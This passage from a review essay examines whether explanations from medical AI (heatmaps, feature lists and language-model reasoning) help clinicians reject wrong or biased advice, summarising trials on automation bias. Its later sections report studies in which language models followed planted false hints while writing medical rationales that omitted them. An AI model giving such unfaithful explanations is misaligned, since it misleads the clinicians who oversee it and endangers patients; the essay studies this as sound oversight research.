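This can go wrong at several points. The display may leave out asthma, or the clinician may not read it. She may mistake the asthma entry for a medical discovery she hadn't heard of. Or she may notice the problem and defer to the model anyway. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it, makes this more likely, and an explanation could strengthen the bias by making bad advice look well founded.

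To find out which of these happens, researchers have to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice. Suppose a model is right about 90% of patients, and its explanations raise clinicians' accuracy by 2 percentage points when it is right but lower it by 10 points when it is wrong. Average accuracy rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points. If a trial reported only this average, the explanations would appear to help, even though they made clinicians less accurate when the model was wrong, which is when people hoped they would help.

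### A biased model and an obvious heatmap

The largest direct test is a randomised trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

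Two of the cases included no model predictions, so that the researchers could measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own. Six included predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from deliberately biased models. The remaining case included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either the predictions alone (231 people) or the predictions with a heatmap for each one (226 people).

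The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers trained to predict age from X-rays but presented to the clinicians as a pneumonia model. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and had expected participants to notice that something was wrong.

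| Predictions shown | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models harmed clinicians' performance far more than the accurate model helped it. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made performance slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage. The trial is strong evidence that heatmaps do not make a biased model safe, but much weaker evidence that they have no effect. Their effect with the accurate model is also uncertain, because their apparent advantage was only 1.5 points and the intervals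 with and without heatmaps overlap widely.

According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss without explanations came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. The clinicians had the history, laboratory results and X-ray, so they could have rejected the predictions without a heatmap.

The heatmaps probably helped so little because clinicians had to work out for themselves what the highlighted areas meant. A clinician has to know that a bright patch marks what the model used, and then realise that the patch over the spine relates to age, not infection. Even then, she may not conclude that the prediction is worthless. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics, so many of them had little reason to treat a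 highlighted spine as a warning.

The trial was a web survey whose participants had a median age of 34, younger than average for their profession. They could not examine the patients or ask a real colleague. Doing either might have helped some of them reject the biased advice.

### Drug doses in intensive care

A group at Imperial College London has studied a harder decision, how to dose treatments for sepsis. In sepsis, an infection leads to a dangerous failure of the circulation, and doctors often have to give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill the patient, but nobody knows the best dose for a given person, so a study can't simply count correct answers.

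In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses for patients shown on a computer screen. Each doctor saw 16 of the 24 patients. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical record. For others, they also saw what their peers had prescribed, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the features that most influenced the suggestion.

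The AI's advice changed the doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. Compared with the doses that doctors chose for the same patients without help, the fluid dose changed by 90 ml an hour with the advice alone and by 85 with the explanation. The vasopressor dose changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Decisions took 79 seconds on average with the advice alone and 83 with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the doctors may have barely read the explanation.

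Some doctors remarked afterwards that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The hope is that explanations will prompt this reaction when advice is unsafe, but the study did not separate safe from unsafe advice, so it can't show whether these doctors had spotted a fault. Nagendran and colleagues also point out that such explanations are hard to design. These models are attractive partly because they may find patterns that doctors don't know about, and an accurate description of such a pattern will look implausible too.

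### Watching doctors' eyes on a simulated ward

The group then ran a more realistic test in a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Doctors assessed six patients with sepsis, one after another, and prescribed both drugs for the next hour. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and four explanations, and the doctors could change their prescriptions.

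The researchers made up both the advice and the explanations. The advice was safe for four patients. For two, it was an extreme overdose or underdose, such as a steep increase in vasopressor for someone with raised blood pressure and infected, leaky heart valves. The explanations covered how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, how it would change the risk of death, which five features mattered most, and which three past patients had most influenced the system.

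The 2024 paper covers the 19 doctors whose eye movements the researchers could record. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) with unsafe advice and 704 with safe advice. The doctors did not clearly look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe: an explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. Nagendran and colleagues attribute nearly all the extra looking to the recommendation itself.

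The increase from 75 to 94 is still about 25%, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few participants to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. These results therefore don't show that alarmed doctors ignored the explanations.

A more serious limitation is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The researchers did this because varying the explanations would have required more groups. The study therefore provides some evidence about whether doctors turn to explanations when advice looks wrong, but not about whether an explanation that reveals a fault would help them.

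*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors in the experiment. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop a recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, which would most likely also have led to the recommendation being stopped.

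This is much better than the clinicians did in the Michigan trial, but we can't attribute the difference to the explanations, because no group worked without them. The doctors could have caught the unsafe advice more simply, since they had just examined the patient and written down their own dose, and the recommended dose was far from it. They did not look at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

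Most of the hidden risks described earlier would be less obvious than an absurd dose. The invented pneumonia model, for example, gives asthmatics a 6% risk of death. That is far too low for an asthmatic who goes home, but it doesn't look extreme on a screen, so a doctor who is good at rejecting absurd doses could still accept it.

Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped them at the rates in this experiment, they would stop about 41 of the 50 unsafe recommendations and about 276 of the 950 safe ones. Nearly seven out of eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. That may do little harm if the doctor's own dose is reasonable, but a hospital could not treat each override as a sign that the doctor had found a fault.

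Stopping advice is also different from being unaffected by it. The researchers measured the influence of the advice on each prescription as

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. If she first chooses 0.10 units, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.08/0.40, or 0.2. She might well say that she had rejected the recommendation, yet her dose has nearly doubled. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this measure between safe and unsafe advice. On average, vasopressor doses changed by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and by 0.01 after a safe one, because the unsafe recommendations were so much further from what the doctors had planned.

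### Surgeons, radiologists and radiographers

Studies of medical images have an advantage over the sepsis experiments because researchers usually know the correct diagnosis. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models.

In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, then also with a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that the surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% were changes for the worse, so the small average benefit came with worse decisions for some patients.

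In an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores made the radiologists less likely to over-rely on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result does not depend on the technical weaknesses of methods such as Guided Backprop. Heatmaps may therefore fail to help radiologists reject wrong advice even when they show exactly what their designers intended.

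In a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, accuracy fell as the researchers added more explanation to the AI's output. In an emergency department, 45 doctors used a covid-19 model with Grad-CAM heatmaps in real time. They did not change any of their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. However, Ud Din and colleagues mention another study in clinical use, at three centres, where diagnosis improved significantly.

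Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied how radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, responded to an unusually poor model. The network they trained did well on its own test set but got only 12 of 21 new arm and hand examinations right. It was 99.3% confident in its wrong answer for one abnormal examination. The 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each received three of the examinations. They first judged the images alone, then saw heatmaps, and finally saw the model's diagnosis and confidence.

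| Group and model's answer | Accuracy on plain images | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, model right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, model wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, model right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers, model wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

When the model was wrong, accuracy fell among both students and qualified radiographers, but it fell more among students. Students changed their minds after 23.5% of heatmaps, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Heatmaps did the clearest harm on examinations that showed an abnormality. On these, the two groups' combined accuracy dropped significantly after they saw the heatmaps, then rose again after they saw the model's diagnosis.

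These results are rough. Many participants looked at the images on their phones, their accuracy without help was barely above 50%, and the fall in accuracy when the model was wrong was not statistically significant. Participants also saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so they had to guess what the heatmap was meant to explain. Someone who sees a bright patch on a wrist may assume that the model has found a fracture there, even if the model then classifies the wrist as normal.

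### Ratings and behaviour

Clinicians usually say they find explanations useful, but the few studies that explicitly tested safety had mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues found 22 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians considered explanations useful for their work, and 20 gave a positive result. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two of those were positive, two were negative, one was mixed and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the model's predictions, although the researchers had deliberately included misclassified cases.

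The Imperial studies found the same gap between how individual doctors rated explanations and how they used them. In the 2023 study, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. On the simulated ward, doctors rated the explanations highly, with an average of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their rating of a particular explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

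The list of influential past patients had the lowest rating on the ward, 1.4, yet doctors looked at it 6.1 times as much as chance would predict for its size on the screen, compared with 3.3 times for the list of important features. The past patients may simply have taken longer to read. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a doctor can stare at something because it confuses her.

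People can also be wrong about whether they have understood an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a test in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's output. A hospital that chooses an explanation tool based on which one its staff like could easily choose one that does nothing to protect patients.

### Whether the content of an explanation matters

An explanation might persuade people whatever its quality. Nagendran and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Shafti and colleagues found that AI advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but that good and poor explanations had about the same effect. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without judging what it said. If clinicians do this too, they may notice a flaw in the reasoning and still follow the advice, or they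 may not look for flaws at all.

Jacobs and colleagues tested clinicians with a tool for choosing antidepressants and deliberately included poor recommendations. Explanations did not prevent clinicians from following the poor recommendations. This fits the Michigan result, though the tools and tasks were very different.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a more direct test of the content of explanations. In 10 cases, clinicians first chose an insulin dose alone, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw that dose with a faulty explanation. The researchers made the faulty explanations by shuffling the features and their contributions, so one laboratory value might appear with the weight of another. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to describe a rare but plausible situation, and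 the clinicians did not know that the explanations were wrong.

This experiment reverses the design of the simulated ward, where the advice varied and the explanation stayed the same. It can show whether clinicians read the explanations at all, because those who do should become less confident when an explanation is nonsense. But if a clinician abandons a good dose because of a bad explanation, that is a mistake from the patient's point of view. The experiment's score combines dose accuracy and confidence, so one would need to look at the two separately to tell how an explanation affects safety.

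A full test has to vary both the advice and the explanation. Nagendran and colleagues suggest six groups, which combine safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. Researchers could then see whether good explanations help clinicians reject unsafe advice, and whether poor explanations lead them to accept unsafe advice or reject safe advice.

### What decides whether a clinician overrides the model

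A clinician can learn something from an explanation only if it tends to look different when the advice is wrong. Let $E$ stand for what the explanation shows. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)}{P(\text{right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}{P(E \mid \text{right})}$$

On the simulated ward, the last fraction was exactly 1, so the explanations could not change a rational doctor's opinion of the advice. Suppose instead that a model is wrong about 10% of patients, and that its heatmap highlights something outside the lungs for 60% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones. The last fraction is then 60/20, or 3, and the odds that a prediction with such a heatmap is wrong are 1/9 × 3, or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A doctor who overruled every such prediction would be overruling correct advice three times out of four.

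These numbers are invented, but sound models can also produce odd heatmaps, as the experiments with planted hospital tags showed. A doctor who has seen many of these may reasonably stop paying attention to them. An odd explanation is usually a better reason to check the patient again than to reject the advice. In the Michigan trial, the biased models' heatmaps were meant to be far more informative than those in this example, and the difficulty was getting clinicians to understand them.

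Expertise partly protects clinicians from bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a radiology study in which specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting poor advice but still made more mistakes because of it. They also cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem. When the advice is good, explanations may be more useful to clinicians with less expertise. Gaube and colleagues found that explanations improved the accuracy of doctors who didn't specialize in reading chest X-rays.

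On the simulated ward, junior doctors made up for their inexperience by asking for help. They wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, and the two groups stopped or passed on similar shares of the unsafe recommendations (94% and 91%). But two junior doctors who had meant to stop the unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse, following a script, argued for it. A second opinion is useful mainly if it comes from someone who isn't just repeating the model's recommendation.

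Time pressure probably matters a good deal, but we can learn little about it from these experiments. The doctors on the simulated ward had no time limit and took about five and a half minutes per patient, while real intensive-care doctors also have to attend to alarms, relatives and other patients. In an editorial on the Michigan trial, quoted by AuntMinnie, Rohan Khera and colleagues expect time pressure to make errors from automation bias worse. If so, explanations that fail in a quiet experiment are unlikely to do better in a busy intensive-care unit.

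*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a simulation that randomly assigns difficult cases to doctors with or without an AI assistant. It measures automation bias by recording how often doctors submit a diagnosis that matches an incorrect suggestion they have seen. Because the simulation only compares doctors with and without the assistant, it can measure the harm from wrong suggestions but not whether an explanation would reduce it.

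Making clinicians think before they accept a recommendation may help. If they write down their own decision first, they can compare it with the advice, as on the simulated ward, although the radiographers also gave their own answer first and many were still misled. Ud Din and colleagues describe two designs that go further. One, tested with 16 clinicians, showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. The other, tested with 10 clinicians, presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side. Accuracy improved there too, and the clinicians became better at judging when to trust the model.

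These were the two positive results among the six safety studies. They are plausible, because comparing two cases takes more attention than glancing at a coloured patch. But the studies had too few participants to show that this kind of explanation protects patients in general. Similar past cases could also mislead doctors. If a doctor sees five asthmatics who survived pneumonia, and the display omits that all five were in intensive care, the cases will make the model's low estimate of risk more convincing.

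Training is the most commonly suggested remedy. Most of the Michigan participants didn't know that a model could be biased, while the Imperial researchers told their doctors beforehand that the AI had passed tests on past data but had not yet been tested prospectively. The Imperial doctors were far better at resisting bad advice, but the bad advice they received was also much more extreme, and neither experiment compared trained with untrained clinicians. Festor and colleagues suspect that a short briefing would have protected the two junior doctors from the nurse's arguments, but they did not test this. The dog-breed experiment suggested that a warning alone may not be enough.

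## Are written explanations from language models better at exposing errors?

With a heatmap or feature list, the clinician has to work out what a coloured patch or a number means. A language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, can give reasons in sentences. If it describes fluid around the left lung, a radiologist can check the scan. If the description is wrong, she can see that without knowing anything about neural networks.

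### More output from the same model

A feature attribution measures a model, however inaccurately, while a written explanation is more output from the model itself. The model generates text one short piece at a time, each depending on what came before, and nothing in this process checks which parts of the patient's record affected the answer. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, therefore treats the explanation as another output that somebody has to evaluate. Reading it doesn't verify the system that produced it, although reading an interpretable model can help verify that model.

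Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. Users often ask for the reasoning first, in a format called chain of thought, and then the text can make a difference. If $x$ is the patient's case, $r$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

The last factor contains $x$ as well as $r$ because the model still has the whole case as input when it produces the answer. A detail of the case can therefore change the answer without appearing in the reasoning, either directly or by changing which reasoning the model writes.

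Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a young asthmatic with pneumonia can go home, and the model has learned that asthmatics do well. Its explanation might include the claim that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, and most doctors would object. But the explanation might instead leave out asthma and list the patient's age, normal blood pressure and lack of confusion, which are all true and good reasons. The doctor could then check every sentence and find nothing wrong, because reading can expose errors in the text but not an influence that the text omits.

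### A trial with 101 radiologists

The best evidence for written explanations is about visible errors. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patient cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which gave 2,020 assessments. Each case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses without a list of options.

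The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group worked without a language model, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, including any mistakes. Of these three, one saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the last saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Output shown | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no support, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed, explanation sound | Wrong diagnoses followed, explanation faulty |
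|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | no such cases | 30.4% |

The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the group with bare diagnoses (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group with lists. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the lists is consistent with this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far more often when they headed a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses.

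The comparison with the bare diagnosis matters more for the claim, and it doesn't fit nearly as well. The published percentages and group sizes are enough to work out the counts:

| | Bare diagnosis | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| All assessments | 480 | 460 |
| GPT-4 right | 360 | 368 |
| GPT-4 right and radiologist agreed | 320 | 340 |
| GPT-4 wrong | 120 | 92 |
| GPT-4 wrong and radiologist agreed | 34 | 28 |

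Radiologists accepted 28% of the wrong diagnoses that came without reasoning and 30% of those that came with it, so the reasoning did not make them less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

The whole 7.2-point advantage came from assessments in which GPT-4's diagnosis was correct and the radiologist agreed with it. These made up 340/460 (73.9%) of assessments in the step-by-step group and 320/480 (66.7%) in the other. About 4.4 of the 7.2 points arose because GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 patients correctly when it reasoned step by step and only 15 when it didn't. The rest arose because radiologists accepted a slightly larger share of the correct diagnoses. The researchers' claim could still hold to a small extent, since the step-by-step group had fewer wrong diagnoses to correct and may have corrected a larger share of them. But even that is uncertain, because GPT-4 may have failed on different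 patients in the two formats.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for the different quality of advice the groups had received. In a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still had about 1.7 times the bare-diagnosis group's odds of answering correctly. When they included only patients for whom the output was right in all formats or wrong in all formats, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the patients for whom the language model's support made more of a difference. It also leaves fewer cases, so the analysis could have missed a real effect.

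The quality of the explanation seems to have had very little effect on whether radiologists accepted a diagnosis. In the step-by-step group, every wrong diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, so the text always contained an error they could have caught. Judging by the counts, 8 of the 16 correct diagnoses also came with faulty explanations. Radiologists accepted 94% of those, compared with 91% of the correct diagnoses that had sound explanations. Perhaps they recognised the disease on the scan and didn't need the text.

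GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including those who had its help. The trial is a poor test of how well doctors can supervise a model, because they would have done better on these cases by copying GPT-4's diagnoses. It does show that asking a language model to reason step by step may well help radiologists on average. The relevant figure for hidden risks is the 30% of wrong diagnoses that the radiologists still accepted.

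### Changing the patient and reading the reasons

Spitzer and colleagues could compare an explanation with the correct diagnosis, but not with what had led GPT-4 to its answer. To look for influences that an explanation omits, researchers change one detail in a case and run the model again. If the answer changes, that detail influenced it, and they can check whether the explanation mentions the detail.

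Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this with patient details in medical exam questions. They collected 50 responses to each question, then estimated how much each detail affected the answer and how often the explanations implied that it did. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the patient's vital signs and refusal of further treatment at least 96% of the time, although neither affected the answer much. On the same question, the patient's mental status on arrival was among the most influential details for one model, yet only about one in ten of its explanations mentioned it. Across the medical questions, GPT-3.5's explanations were moderately faithful, and those from the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were less so.

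Mental status is reasonable to consider, so the answer may have been safe even though the explanation left it out. But such an explanation misleads a doctor about when to expect a different answer. She would think that the blood pressure mattered, and might not realise that a note about confusion could change the recommendation.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. In one experiment, they added a hint to each question saying which option was correct, and this hint was sometimes false.

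| Model | Accuracy without hint | Chose the option in a false hint | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Explanations that mentioned the false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 | almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 74 | almost none |

GPT-5's and Gemini's explanations gave medical reasons for wrong answers without mentioning the hint that the answers came from. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but Claude still followed it. Afolabi and colleagues searched for mentions with a program that looks for certain wordings. The program agreed with their manual spot checks, but it may have missed subtle mentions.

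Nobody puts a line with the answer into a real medical record, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat such a line as an instruction. These are fair objections, but records do contain something similar. A referral letter may give a suspected diagnosis, and an earlier doctor's opinion may appear in every later note. If that opinion is wrong, and the model adopts it and lists only the symptoms that happen to fit, the next doctor will think she has an independent second opinion when the model has only repeated the first. Models that learn from doctors' suspicions have the same problem, but here the explanation adds a medical argument that makes it harder to see. Afolabi and colleagues did not test notes like these, and they call for experiments with more realistic errors, such as contradictory vital signs or mixed-up records from two patients.

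Another objection is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. A paper cited in *Beyond What They Say* (2026) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) also distinguishes between mentioning planted hints and being faithful in ordinary use, though it cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary use too. The difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one is important for a general theory of these models, but it is less reassuring to a doctor looking for a hidden risk, because she needs to know about the influences an explanation leaves out.

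### Taking the stated reasons away

Another test is to remove the words in the question that correspond to a reason the model gave, and see whether its answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this with 150 medical exam questions and six models, most of them small or specialised. Removing a stated reason changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues found a rate of about 10% for reasoning steps in their three larger models.

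These low figures are weaker evidence than the hint experiment. One of Bolla and colleagues' questions describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect to support its answer, which rested on a genetic condition called DiGeorge syndrome. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not, so Bolla and colleagues class the facial features as a rationalisation. But both findings can point to the syndrome, and a model that weighed both could easily reach the same answer with only one of them. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would still make that diagnosis without the cough.

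The same reasoning may explain why removing a reason changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones, which Bolla and colleagues call a paradox. Easy questions probably contain more evidence than a model needs. Some of the changes may also be chance. The six models gave their usual answer in only 73% to 96% of repeated runs on the same question, so some answers would have changed without the edit. The measure counts these changes as signs of faithfulness, and Bolla and colleagues found that models with less consistent answers scored as more faithful.

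Afolabi and colleagues also conclude that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them. They calculated the rate of improvement among questions that a model had first got wrong, and the rate of harm among those it had got right. GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to improve, so its rate of improvement is based on very few cases. Overall, the removals slightly lowered the accuracy of all three models.

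*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a test that avoids some of these problems by editing the written reasoning instead of the case. A language model changes one important detail in a medical image model's reasoning, such as the side of the body or the size of a lesion, so that the text supports a different answer. If the image model's answer changes to match, the text contributed to it, but other influences could still be missing from the text.

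### Doctors with deliberately wrong advice

An experiment in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested how well doctors catch visible errors in a language model's recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants looked at the recommendations.

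Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. Part of the difference may exist because correct advice raised the comparison group's scores, and the trial can't separate this from harm done by the errors. The trial still suggests that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

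*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the same physicians' answers with and without a language model. Across 736 responses from 46 physicians, accuracy rose from 70.8% without the model to 82.6% with it. The physicians also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when they saw no support, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it. They were also more willing to take correct advice when they saw support, adopting it 77% of the time rather than 34%.

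The researchers didn't assign the supporting sources at random. Wrong answers that are nearly right probably come with better sources, and a doctor who already believes an answer may more readily judge that a source supports it. Even so, the result is a warning about relying on a doctor's ability to check written explanations, which is their main attraction. She can look up a reference, confirm that it says what the model claims, and still reach the wrong diagnosis for this patient.

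It's less clear whether fluent writing itself makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. In the radiologist trial, participants accepted wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the step-by-step output, which averaged 189 words, or the bare diagnosis, which averaged 63. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

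Patients are probably worse than doctors at noticing such errors. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues gave explanations, some written by language models, to laypeople and primary care physicians who were diagnosing skin conditions. The explanations increased automation bias among the laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Afolabi and colleagues asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The doctors saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople liked all three about equally. Laypeople tended to find GPT-5's answers harder to understand when doctors considered them more accurate and complete.

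*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to make doctors more careful when using a newer model. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case. The colour reflected the average rating that three language models from different families gave the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

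The improvement came from a check outside the explanation, which seems more promising than longer explanations. But deliberate errors are easy for this check to catch, because the researchers had inserted them by hand and the other three models were unlikely to make the same mistakes. If several models had learned the same false idea about asthma from the same medical literature, the light might well have been green. All of these trials also used errors that were visible in the recommendation. None tested whether doctors can detect an influence that the text omits, and it's hard to see how they could do so by reading.

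### Older and newer models

Most of this evidence is about models that their developers have since replaced. Spitzer and colleagues ran their trial in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. The experiments that changed patients' details used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The hint experiment is more recent, but the models it tested, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the leading ones. Newer models may mention hints more often or follow them less.

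Earlier research found that language models pick up irrelevant patterns in the position of the answers and then invent other reasons for their choice. This weakness had largely disappeared in the three models that Afolabi and colleagues tested. After seeing examples in which the correct answer was always option B, the models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases when it was wrong on the next question.

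Visible errors may be getting rarer too. In 450 ratings of the three models' answers to patients' questions, the five doctors flagged an invented fact only once. This is good for patients, but it also means that a doctor who checks the text for mistakes will usually find none, even when something the text leaves out determined the answer. She would learn more by changing a detail, such as the previous doctor's diagnosis, and asking again, but only if she already suspects that detail.

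## How should explanation quality be evaluated for medical decision support?

A doctor who checks an explanation for mistakes is judging whether it is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model or how it affects her decisions. Researchers often measure only one of these three things and report the result as the quality of the explanation.

Suppose a model detects pneumonia on X-rays, and its heatmap marks either the lungs or the hospital's tag in the corner.

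| | Heatmap marks the lungs | Heatmap marks the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the lungs | Faithful and plausible | Unfaithful and implausible: a false alarm |
| Model uses the tag | Unfaithful but plausible: the fault stays hidden | Faithful but implausible: the fault is visible |

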